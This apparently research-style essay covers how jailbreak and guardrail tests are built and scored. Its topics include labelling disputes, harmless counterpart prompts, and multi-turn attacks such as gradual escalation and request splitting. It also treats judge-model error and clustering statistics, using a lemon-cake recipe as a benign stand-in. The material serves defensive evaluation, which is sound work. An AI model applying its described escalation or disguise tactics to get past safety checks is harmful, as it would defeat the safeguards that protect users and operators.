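A rewrite can leave out the request it was supposed to disguise. A language model asked to hide "Give me a recipe for lemon cake" in a story might write a scene about a baker without including the request. A guardrail should let that prompt through, but the tester will count it as a bypass.

Counting attacks that have lost their request in this way can make the guardrail look worse than it is and the whole system look better. Suppose 160 of 800 attacks have this flaw and the guardrail allows all of them. It also allows 30% of the other 640, or 192. The measured bypass rate is then (192 + 160)/800, or 44%, instead of 30%. If the model behind the guardrail gives harmful answers to half of the 192 real attacks, the attack success rate should be 96/640, or 15%, but the tester will report 96/800, or 12%.

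A program can check an encoded attack by decoding it and comparing it with the seed. Checking rewritten prose requires a filter, as in *WildTeaming at Scale*, or a human reader. Translation needs particular care. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) adapted 739 FORTRESS pairs and 496 new ones for Korea. Translators unscrambled any scrambled text in an attack, translated it and scrambled it again. If a prompt named an American institution or place, they substituted a comparable Korean one, then translated the result back into English to check that the intent was the same.

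### When people disagree about the label

Sometimes a prompt still contains the original request, but people disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose a prompt asks for a scene in which a retired baker remembers making lemon cake, "with enough detail to make readers hungry". One labeller sees a disguised request for the recipe, and another a request for fiction. If the guardrail allows the prompt, its developer may have agreed with the second labeller.

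Prompts that are only disputably attacks can have a large effect on a bypass rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts are disputable, and the guardrail allows all of them along with 200 of the 900 clear attacks. The bypass rate is 30% if the disputable prompts count as attacks and 22% if the tester leaves them out. Publishing both figures would show how much the rate depends on the labels.

Selecting only successful attacks increases the share of disputable cases. If a builder keeps only the 300 attacks that got through, a third of the new set is disputable, compared with a tenth of the original. Phang and colleagues found this pattern in their language tests, where the filtered set contained a disproportionate share of the questions on which human labellers had disagreed. Comparisons between models then depend on the most contentious labels, though Phang and colleagues don't conclude that those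 questions are worthless.

Testers can detect the problem by having several people label the same items independently. For MLCommons' version 1.0, nine reviewers labelled 40 model responses. They agreed closely on whether a response was unsafe (0.88), but less on whether it treated harmful behaviour as acceptable (0.54) and how much practical help it gave (0.63). One person then labelled the remaining 819 responses, so there is no measure of agreement for those.

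FORTRESS's rubrics consist of specific questions, which leave less room for dispute. People may disagree about whether an answer is dangerous but agree that it gives an oven temperature. Knight and colleagues compared the judge models' answers with human ones, rewrote ambiguous questions, and then discarded the 60 rubrics with the lowest agreement. The judges agreed with people 89% of the time on the public set, but the figure would probably have been lower if those rubrics had been kept.

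A rubric's wording can also set policy. Some of FORTRESS's original rubric questions penalised an answer for lacking a warning or disclaimer. Lee and colleagues removed those questions from ROK-FORTRESS, so the same answer could be scored as partly harmful in FORTRESS and harmless in ROK-FORTRESS.

### Adding the counterparts

The training experiments in *WildTeaming at Scale* show what a tester would miss without harmless disguised prompts. The researchers trained one version of a model on all four kinds of prompt in WildJailbreak and another on only the harmful kinds.

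| Training data from WildJailbreak | Attack success rate | Harmless disguised prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Harmful and harmless prompts | 1.7% | 1.6% |

On harmful prompts alone, the first version looks slightly better. In fact, it refuses more than half of the innocent requests that resemble attacks.

FORTRESS's benign prompts cover the same subject as the attack but ask for innocent information, such as the history of a famous robbery. They test only whether a model avoids a topic altogether, not whether it would refuse a harmless request in the same disguise as the attack.

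FORTRESS also doesn't pair each attack with a plain harmful version, so its scores don't show how much the disguise contributed. When Lee and colleagues tested disguised requests, models gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, which suggested that a request in Korean made them more cautious. The researchers also tested the requests without the disguises. Closed models were still slightly less harmful in Korean, but open models were more harmful in Korean than in English. Part of the apparent caution had therefore come from disguises that worked less well in translation.

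### A plan for 100 seeds

Suppose the lemon cake company wants a small test set with 100 seeds and eight tactics. For each seed, a writer adds a harmless twin, such as a request for hot chocolate, and the tester applies the eight tactics to both.

| | Plain | Disguised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Harmless | 100 | 800 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 1,600 | 1,800 |

If three people label every prompt as harmful or harmless, they produce 5,400 labels. If two people also check whether each of the 1,600 disguised prompts still carries its original request, they add 3,200 judgments. The total of 8,600 judgments would take about 143 hours at one minute each.

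A faster plan is to label only the 200 plain prompts and give each disguised prompt the label of its plain version if it passes the check. That takes 600 labels and 3,200 checks, or about 63 hours. But it assumes that disguising a request never changes whether it is harmful, which is doubtful when the disguise is fiction.

These labels are enough to test any number of input classifiers, because each classifier outputs its own verdict. Measuring attack success takes more work for each system tested, because the judge has to score every response. Five complete systems would produce 9,000 responses, 4,500 of them to harmful prompts.

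### Deciding what to publish

The company might publish half of its set and keep the rest for later tests, since developers can train on anything public. A random split of the 800 attacks would work badly, because most seeds and all eight tactics would appear in both halves. Instead, it can divide the seeds and the tactics separately:

| | Four public tactics | Four hidden tactics |
|---|---|---|
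| 50 public seeds | 200 attacks, published | 200 attacks, held back |
| 50 hidden seeds | 200 attacks, held back | 200 attacks, held back |

If a guardrail later improves on the published attacks and the hidden seeds but not on the hidden tactics, that suggests it has learned the public disguises. Each harmless twin should go in the same group as its attack, and variants of the same tactic should stay together.

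Builders differ in what they release. The WildJailbreak prompts are public. JailbreakBench requires researchers who submit results to publish their attacks. Knight and colleagues published 500 FORTRESS attacks and kept the rest private. They published the 500 because they expected this to help defensive research more than attackers, and they told the developers of the tested models beforehand.

Maple and colleagues published much less for version 1.0. They withheld the names of the specific attacks, the rewritten prompts, the code and the record of which attack went with which seed. They give two reasons. First, a working attack is useful to people who want to cause harm, and MLCommons can't recall it once it is public. Developers also can't fix copies of the tested open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Second, developers could train their models against published prompts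 and raise their scores without making the models more robust in general.

This secrecy makes the results hard for outsiders to check, because they can't repeat the test, look for attacks that lost their request or dispute individual labels. MLCommons itself found the problem with Qwen2.5-7B and excluded one of its original 12 attacks because the judge couldn't evaluate the answers properly. A reader without access to the attacks would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

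Hidden tactic names also make it harder to apply a score to a particular mix of attacks, although version 1.0 gives averages for broad categories. Role-play and templates led to unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text each did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time.

MLCommons also lets approved auditors and researchers inspect the full records, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. That provides some outside scrutiny, but everyone else has to trust MLCommons and the reviewers it approves.

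## How are attacks spread over a conversation measured?

Each attack in FORTRESS and in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmarks is a single message. An attacker can also spread an attack over several messages, changing course after a refusal and building on the model's earlier replies. Researchers call this a multi-turn attack, where a turn is one message and its reply. To test a guardrail against such attacks, testers must decide things that single-message tests don't require, starting with what counts as one attack.

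### Why gradual requests are hard to catch

Suppose a user asks the lemon cake company's chatbot what flour does in a cake, then which cakes suit citrus fruit, then how much sugar balances the juice of two lemons. A classifier that reads one message at a time finds no forbidden request. But the model reads the whole conversation each time, including its own earlier answers. By the time the user asks for an oven temperature, the model has discussed lemon cake for several turns, and the most natural continuation is another helpful answer.

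This is gradual escalation, often called Crescendo after a published version of it. A user can also split the task by asking separately for the ingredients, quantities and baking time, then assembling the recipe. Or the user can ask openly and, after a refusal, try again with a new reason or a narrower question.

Innocent users also reframe requests when a chatbot has misunderstood them. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) introduced a benchmark of such cases, in which users make a harmful-sounding request and then explain their harmless purpose. A guardrail that treated every reframed request as an attack would wrongly block these users, so a multi-turn test set needs harmless conversations as well as harmful ones.

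Models trained to resist single-message attacks can still fail when the attack escalates over a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version hardened with circuit breakers, which alter a model's internal activations to prevent harmful output. Both versions refused ten harmful requests made directly, but automated escalation got past both. Earlier research found that circuit breakers cut the success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8% on average.

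### One conversation, several results

Suppose the company forbids only complete recipes, and a user sends its chatbot six messages. The first is about flour. The second openly asks for a lemon cake recipe, and the classifier blocks it. The next three ask for the usual ingredients, the quantities for eight people, and the oven temperature and time, and the model answers each one. The sixth asks which tea to serve. The user now has the recipe, but what the tester records depends on the counting rule:

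| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Messages that the classifier allows | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Replies that contain the whole recipe | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Conversations whose last reply contains the recipe | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| Conversations whose replies together contain the recipe | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Conversations in which the classifier blocks something | 1 of 1 (100%) |

The last row would look like a perfect result for the guardrail, but the user carried on after being blocked. That result would be fair if a block ended the conversation or closed the account.

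Published studies use different rules to score a conversation. According to *SEMA-Auto* (2026), the standard attack success rate judges only the final reply, so a conversation counts as one attempt, like a single prompt. The alternative counts a success if any reply up to a turn limit is harmful. *Useless but Safe?* scores every reply from 1 to 5 for harm and gives the conversation the score of its most harmful reply. Neither rule would catch a recipe spread over three replies unless the judge also considered the earlier replies. According to *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence for conversations, one partly helpful answer is rarely a violation in itself but can show where a conversation is heading.

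The choice of unit can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a tester runs 100 six-turn attacks on each of two models and judges every reply:

| | Harmful replies, of 600 | Per-turn rate | Conversations with a harmful reply, of 100 | Per-conversation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 5% | 30 | 30% |
| Model B | 60 | 10% | 12 | 12% |

Model A gives one harmful reply in each of 30 conversations. Model B gives harmful replies in fewer conversations, but gives five in a row each time. An operator who wants to know how many attackers get a harmful reply should use the per-conversation rate, which is lower for B.

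The chance of a false positive also grows with the length of a conversation. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of harmless ten-message conversations. In practice the errors probably cluster in conversations on sensitive topics, so the classifier would interrupt fewer conversations but interrupt some of them several times.

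### Who writes the next message

A tester can write all the messages in advance. Every system then receives the same attack, which makes comparison easy. But a message such as "now add the quantities to that list" makes no sense if the model never gave a list, and the attack may then fail for a reason unrelated to safety.

The alternative is an adaptive script, in which a person or another language model reads each reply before writing the next message. This is closer to what a real attacker does. But each system then faces different messages, and the result depends partly on the skill of whoever writes them. A compromise is to fix the goals, strategies, attacking model and turn limit, and let only the wording vary.

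The limit on turns matters because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attack methods, warns that one method may beat another only because it has a larger search budget, meaning more turns, retries or strategies. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the search budget is reported with it.

### What the guardrail gets to read

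A classifier can read the latest message, the last few, or the whole conversation. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, measured the difference for four separate classifiers. Their 2,653 test cases are tasks for computer-use agents, AI systems that run commands and edit files. Most split a harmful goal into steps that look like routine work, such as debugging. The researchers gave the classifiers the first step, then the first two, and so on. This is the percentage of tasks that each classifier flagged:

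| Classifier | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11 | 11.61 | 22.04 | 27.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30 | 5.28 | 11.46 | 16.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36 | 3.58 | 9.52 | 15.30 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87 | 3.51 | 10.32 | 16.21 |

Reading everything helped a great deal, but the bypass rate was still 73% for Llama Guard and about 84% for the others. The largest Qwen3Guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest and did no better, so Feng and colleagues suspect the training data instead of the size. (Some of them work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3Guard, though the results hardly flatter it.)

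The test cases are all harmful, so the table can't show whether the classifiers detected the emerging goal or were just more likely to flag longer text. The classifiers also read only the instructions, and an agent's actions might have revealed more. The tasks are for agents, so the rates may not apply to ordinary chat.

A test of a guardrail that follows the whole conversation must also define when the guardrail should step in. *TRACE* (2026) scores each turn on two questions. The first is whether the turns so far have made a harmful direction apparent, even if the current message has a harmless answer. The second is whether a natural, helpful answer to the current message would contain harmful material. When the lemon cake user asks for ingredients right after being refused the recipe, the answer is arguably yes to the first question and no to the second.

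*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring time to detect, which is how far the conversation gets before the guardrail raises an alarm. An alarm at the fourth message, before the model gives the quantities, keeps the recipe incomplete, but an alarm at the sixth comes too late. A bypass rate based only on whether the guardrail ever raised an alarm would treat the two as equal.

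### Cisco's test of closed models

In May 2026 Cisco published a comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report on 30,090 single prompts, 2,006 for each model, and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, about 466 for each. These are attack success rates for some of the models:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
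|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

(The single-turn rates for the two Nova models, which Amazon makes, follow from their published multi-turn rates and differences.)

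The rates for eight of the 15 models changed by more than 15 points between the two tests; five rose and three, all Nova models, fell. Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters and system prompts that a finished product usually adds, so the rates mostly reflect trained refusals. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that added guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. The study doesn't measure how much they reduce it.

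Cisco sells AI security products, including multi-turn testing, so it has a commercial interest in finding large gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have released newer models since the study, so its rates shouldn't be applied to those.

### Did both tests use the same requests?

The differences in the table would measure the effect of a conversation only if both tests started from the same requests. Conley and Chang don't report any shared starting requests, and they describe their design as "comparative rather than causal". The single-turn test used a fixed bank of prompts, while the multi-turn test used an attacker who adapted to the replies. The two tests also report results in different categories, so a reader can't match them by topic.

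Many of the single prompts were also already disguised, for instance through impersonation or paraphrase, and Cisco's team had chosen some of them because they tended to succeed. GPT-5.4's 2.74% is therefore not a miss rate on undisguised requests, and its 22-point rise is not a resilience gap as MLCommons defines it.

The Nova results are the clearest sign of a mismatch between the single-turn and multi-turn tests. An attacker allowed several messages can stop after one, so the best multi-turn attack on any request is at least as strong as the best single message. Nova Lite's rate can fall by 35 points only if the two tests differed in their requests, tactics or scoring, or if the adaptive attacker missed single messages that would have worked. The same differences could equally have enlarged the rises for other models.

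It is also unclear what counts as one attack. Conley and Chang define a multi-turn attack as an attempt in which the attacker can adapt across turns, but they also count 1,456 conversations, which averages about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If each conversation contained the same number of attacks, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 11.16% per attack could mean that anywhere from 11% to 54% of conversations had at least one success. The lower figure applies if the successes were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, and the higher one if each success was in a different conversation.

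Comparing models within the multi-turn test avoids the mismatch between the two tests. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude.

### The effect of reasoning

Grok 4.1 Fast allows the same kind of comparison because xAI offers it with and without reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. With reasoning on, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by about half, from 88.30% to 43.47%. The single-turn rate fell by about 30%, from 34.15% to 23.98%.

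A 45-point drop is far too large to be sampling error. The extra step may let the model consider where a conversation is going before it answers, which would explain why it helped more in the multi-turn test, but Conley and Chang didn't test this. Their evidence also comes from one model, whose multi-turn rate was still the third highest of the 15 even with reasoning. People who use a product built on Grok usually can't see which setting the operator chose, so Conley and Chang want providers to publish how such settings affect safety.

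### Which strategies do the work

The five strategies had fairly similar average success rates across Cisco's 15 models, from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play. The models differed far more, with a gap of at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable model under each strategy.

In other settings, a single technique can account for nearly all of the multi-turn effect. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an AI agent to make unauthorized payments. In the middle levels of the test, attacks using forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. All other techniques combined succeeded nine times in more than 30,000 single-turn attempts and 18 times in more than 30,000 multi-turn attempts. *APort Vault* therefore recommends reporting results by technique instead of as one overall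 ratio.

### Cisco's earlier test of open-weight models

Cisco found larger rises in an earlier study of eight open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025). The average attack success rate was 13.11% for single prompts and 64.21% for conversations, most of which ran for five to ten turns. Mistral Large-2 had the highest multi-turn rate, 92.78%. The paper describes multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful as single prompts, but the rates in its table differ by factors of 1.7 to 8.5.

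This study has the same weakness as the later one. The single prompts were a random sample of 1,024 from Cisco's private database, while the conversations pursued 96 predefined goals with five strategies each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and scored the replies.

Google's Gemma-3-1B-IT had the lowest multi-turn rate, 25.86%, which Chang and colleagues attribute to Google's emphasis on safety training. But its single-turn rate, 15.33%, was slightly above average. It was also by far the smallest model tested, with about a billion parameters, so it may just have been worse at following long conversations.

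The average multi-turn rate for the 15 closed models in 2026 works out at 27.5%, less than half the open-weight average. The two averages are hard to compare, because the earlier study counted success per conversation and the later one counted it per attack.

### Human attackers

In the best-known human test, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) recruited experienced red teamers to attack four hardened models, all based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each of 240 harmful requests, one person had 30 minutes and as many turns as they liked. If that attempt failed a check or only partly succeeded, another person could start from scratch, up to a limit of three people per request.

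Li and colleagues compared people's attacks with six automated single-turn attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the six worked. On the three models where they could run both, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher. On the fourth, people succeeded 70.4% of the time, while the model's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks in their own tests.

Of the successful human attacks, 91.62% took more than one turn. Nobody asked the red teamers to try the same requests in a single message, so we can't tell how many of these attacks needed a conversation. People also differed from the programs in skill, time and the number of fresh starts, and Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They left out separate guard models, so the study doesn't show how well a classifier would have done.

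Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ) is a published set of 537 successful attack conversations, containing 2,912 prompts. It omits the models' replies. Replaying the set against a newer model means sending fixed prompts that their writers had adapted to a different model's replies.

### How much does the conversation itself add?

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the conversation because it tested the same prompts in single-turn and multi-turn form. The single-turn versions succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn versions 24.1%, a gap of only 3 points.

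That average is small, but there were larger differences in which prompts worked. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as a conversation and 8.3% only as a single message. For GPT-3.5, no attack worked only as a conversation, and some worked only as a single message. Testing with single messages alone would therefore have missed many of the attacks that worked on Claude 3 Opus, but none that worked on GPT-3.5.

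The models are old, and the study spread an existing attack over several turns instead of letting an attacker improvise, so it doesn't capture what adapting to the replies adds. Later research suggests that much of the advantage of attacking over several turns comes from adapting. *M2S* (2025) found that successful conversations often worked as well or better when condensed into one message. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that, on average, about half of an attacker's messages were enough to get as far as the full conversation had. The other messages may still have helped the attacker find out what to ask. If so, testing a classifier only on finished conversations means testing it on attacks that someone has already refined. Testing it against a live attacker also gives it the chance to stop the search early.

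## How is a successful bypass scored, and how uncertain is the number?

To score a whole system instead of an input classifier, a person or program must judge whether each answer was harmful, which is often hard when the request was disguised.

Three replies to disguised requests for a lemon cake recipe show how the crudest scoring method can fail. The first reply apologizes and then gives the full recipe. The second is a baker's memoir that mentions lemons but no quantities. The third is a garbled attempt to decode a cipher. The method would count the first as a refusal and the other two as successful attacks, although only the first gives the user a recipe.

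### Five ways to score an answer

The crudest method, keyword matching, counts any answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. It takes almost no compute, but it doesn't check whether the answer contains anything harmful.

A trained classifier learns from answers that people have labelled. It is fast and gives consistent results, though it may do badly on answers unlike its training examples. A prompted model is a general chat model instructed to label each answer. It is easy to adapt to a new policy, but its labels depend on which model is used and how the instructions are worded.

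A rubric, like those Knight and colleagues wrote for FORTRESS, breaks the decision into narrower questions. A model usually answers these questions, so rubric scores can have the same errors as a prompted model's scores.

Testers check all these methods against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Labellers also need a definition of harm. If a recipe calls for salt instead of sugar, a labeller who asks whether the model tried to comply will count the answer as a successful bypass, but one who asks whether the answer is useful may not.

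### Crude scoring exaggerated early results

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were vacuous or incoherent. They concluded that many papers had counted any answer without an explicit refusal as a success.

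Their own scoring method, StrongREJECT, asks a model whether the answer is a refusal, then how specific and how convincing it is. The last two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

A refusal sets "refused" to 1, so the score is 0. The baker's memoir might be rated 2 for being specific and 4 for being convincing. Those ratings are rescaled to 0.25 and 0.75, and their average gives a score of 0.5.

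Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with the median rating of five people on 1,361 answers. The answers came from 17 attacks on four models, one of which had no safety training. A positive number in this table means that the method overstated harm:

| Scoring method | Average error on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.484 |
| GPT-4 with a five-point harm scale | +0.208 |
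| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | +0.013 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 |

Keyword matching overstated harm by almost half the scale and tended to rank attacks in the opposite order from people, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The StrongREJECT rubric and HarmBench's classifier were both close to the human ratings on average, so a rubric isn't the only way to get an accurate average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and the rubric was still typically off by about 0.2 on answers that people rated at least partly harmful.

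### Disguise also affects the judge

Newer studies show that the choice of judge still changes which attacks look strongest. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. They scored the results with keywords, a trained classifier and a model following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are average success rates, in percent:

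| Attack | Keywords | Classifier | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little text online | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Nested fiction | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| All eight attacks | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation was the strongest attack by the first two measures and the weakest by the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In the lemon cake example, the model would reply "A recipe for lemon cake" and stop, which neither refuses the request nor fulfills it. It is harder to say which judge was right about nested fiction, because the study had no human labels to compare them with.

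In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) isolated the effect of the judge by giving eight judge models the same 900 answers and the same instructions to label each one as a refusal, evasive, compliant or gibberish. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 1.0% of the answers compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labelled 24.8% compliant. On 900 answers from a second model, Llama-3.1-8B labelled none compliant and Claude Opus 5 labelled 179 compliant.

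Even so, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the study's reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of that second set. High agreement is weak evidence of a judge's quality when most answers are easy, and the reference judge had labelled 71.6% of these answers refusals. A judge that called every answer a refusal would therefore have agreed with it almost as often as Llama-3.1-8B did.

The judges' errors varied with how the requests were disguised. In the first set, the reference judge found 26 compliant answers to requests framed as fiction. Two small judges labelled none of them compliant, while gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 compliant. The instructions described an evasive answer as one that retreats into fiction or disclaimers without harmful detail, and the small judges apparently based their labels on the fiction without accounting for the detail. For encoded requests, the judges labelled between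 49 and 100 of the 100 answers as something other than a refusal, because the instructions had no suitable category for a garbled decoding.

The reference judge wasn't necessarily right either. Human labellers rated about 27% of answers in the first set as compliant, compared with the reference judge's 16.5% on the same items. The human sample was small, and the labellers often disagreed with the reference judge about the answers it had classed as evasive.

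*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found errors in the opposite direction. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models, collected the answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were labeled harmful, though the paper seems to attach its percentages to the wrong categories. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier that had done so well in 2024, did only slightly better than chance.

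The title overstates the problem, because the test left out every answer that the first judge had rated safe. Those include most plain refusals, which should be easy for any judge to score. If judges make similar mistakes, a set chosen this way will contain many answers that they all misjudge. The test also can't show how much harm the first judge missed. Bin Safi's test could reveal missed harm, which helps explain why one study found success rates too high and the other too low.

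The researchers also show why false alarms matter more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one in 100. A tester who counts a request as broken after one flag would then record a false success. In one of the paper's comparisons, an attack that samples many answers had the highest success rate before correction for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

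Asking several judges to vote helps only if they make different mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the opposite label from the one people gave.

### MLCommons' judge

The 20-point resilience gap in version 0.5 of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark also depends on an automated judge. Goel and colleagues compared five candidates on 921 items with known labels, which they had altered using the benchmark's attack techniques. The last column below is a calculation from the two error rates, showing what each judge would report if 20% of answers were truly harmful:

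| Candidate | Harmful answers passed | Harmless answers flagged | Reported rate if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen) | 17.1% | 29.7% | 40% |
| 2 | 84.8% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 75.9% | 78% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 12.9% | 23% |
| 5 | 37.3% | 18.2% | 27% |

Goel and colleagues chose the first because they thought passing a harmful answer was worse than flagging a harmless one. They acknowledge that its accuracy wouldn't be acceptable for version 1.0, but argue that it gives a stable enough signal for grading. Stability only means that repeated runs agree. In Bin Safi's study, three runs of the reference judge disagreed on 12.1% of the answers in the first set, yet the overall compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0%. Averaging over many answers reduces random errors but doesn't correct a tendency to flag harmless answers.

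If the error rates are known, a tester can correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true rate and the one a judge reports:

observed rate = share of harmful answers flagged × true rate + share of harmless answers flagged × (1 − true rate)

MLCommons' judge flagged 82.9% of harmful answers and 29.7% of harmless ones. Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − 0.297) ÷ (1 − 0.171 − 0.297)

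The observed rate for disguised requests was 39.93%, so the corrected rate is 0.1023 ÷ 0.532, or about 19%. The observed rate for plain requests was 20.11%, so the corrected rate is −0.0959 ÷ 0.532, or about −18%.

A negative rate is impossible. A judge that flags 29.7% of harmless answers should flag at least 29.7% of all answers, even for a system that never gives a harmful one. This judge flagged only 20.11% of the answers to plain requests, so it must have flagged no more than about 20% of the harmless ones. Its errors therefore differed between plain and disguised requests, or the 921 test items were unlike the answers in the benchmark, or both.

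This makes the size of the gap very uncertain. Suppose the test items do represent the answers to disguised requests, so the true rate there is 19.2%, and the judge passes 17.1% of harmful answers in both cases. The gap then depends on how often it wrongly flags answers to plain requests:

| Harmless answers to plain requests flagged | True rate, plain | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 19.1 |
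| 15% | 7.5% | 11.7 |
| 10% | 13.9% | 5.4 |
| 5% | 19.4% | −0.2 |

The gap could also be larger than MLCommons reported. If the judge flagged 15% of harmless answers to both kinds of request, the corrected rates would be 7.5% and 36.7%, a gap of 29 points.

Models may well give more unsafe answers under attack, but the fact that all 39 did worse isn't strong evidence for this. A judge that mistakes disguised harmless answers for harmful ones would make every model look worse. Version 1.0 is better evidence because it used a different judge and still showed more unsafe answers to disguised requests.

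The error rates are also estimates. If about half of the 921 items were harmless, sampling error alone would mean the 29.7% could be anywhere from roughly 25% to 34%. The corrected rate for disguised requests would then be between 12% and 25%.

### A thousand attacks can carry the information of 182

Attacks built from the same seed share its topic and wording, so a guardrail that misses one is more likely to miss the others. Statisticians call this clustering, and testers often ignore it when they compute a margin of error, treating each attack as independent. A correlation, ρ, measures the strength of the clustering. It is 0 if attacks from the same seed are no more likely to have the same outcome than attacks from different seeds, and 1 if they always have the same outcome.

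With m attacks per seed, the number of independent attacks that would carry the same information is:

effective number = total number of attacks ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

For 100 seeds with ten attacks each and a correlation of 0.5 between outcomes from the same seed, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182. If 300 of the 1,000 attacks get through, treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 33% for the bypass rate. Accounting for the clustering by seed widens it to 23% to 37%.

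Writing more variants of the same seeds adds little information. With 100 seeds and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of attacks cannot exceed 200, however many variants the tester writes. Five hundred seeds with two variants each also make 1,000 attacks, but they carry as much information as about 667 independent attacks. The correlation of 0.5 is only an example, and a tester should estimate it from the results.

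Two guardrails tested on the same attacks should be compared with a paired test, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 300 of 1,000 attacks get past guardrail A, 260 get past guardrail B, and 240 get past both. The difference is 4 percentage points. An unpaired test gives a standard error of 2.0 points, so the difference is barely significant. A paired test uses only the 80 attacks on which the guardrails disagree and gives a standard error of 0.9 points, so B looks clearly better.

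That result is also misleading if the attacks are clustered. The 60 attacks that passed only A might be all ten variants of each of six seeds, and the 20 that passed only B all ten variants of each of two seeds. The evidence is then eight seeds, split six to two. If the guardrails were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time.

A tester can handle both problems by resampling whole seeds:

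1. Draw 100 seeds at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. For each seed drawn, keep all its attacks and both guardrails' verdicts on them.
3. Calculate the difference between the two bypass rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

In this example, that range would include zero.

Bin Safi used intervals that allow for clustering. Requests from one source drew answers other than refusals 15.3 percentage points more often than requests from another. Adjusting for the types of harm in each source reduced the difference to 11.4 points, with an interval that included zero.

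None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. A benchmark with 100,000 answers can have a tiny sampling error and still be off by 20 points if the judge flags too many harmless answers as harmful.

### When success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid. They illustrate the first condition with a medical analogy. If a larger share of patients survive two years on one treatment than survive three years on another, that doesn't show the first treatment is better. The comparison described earlier, of 392 responses per prompt with one, has the same flaw.

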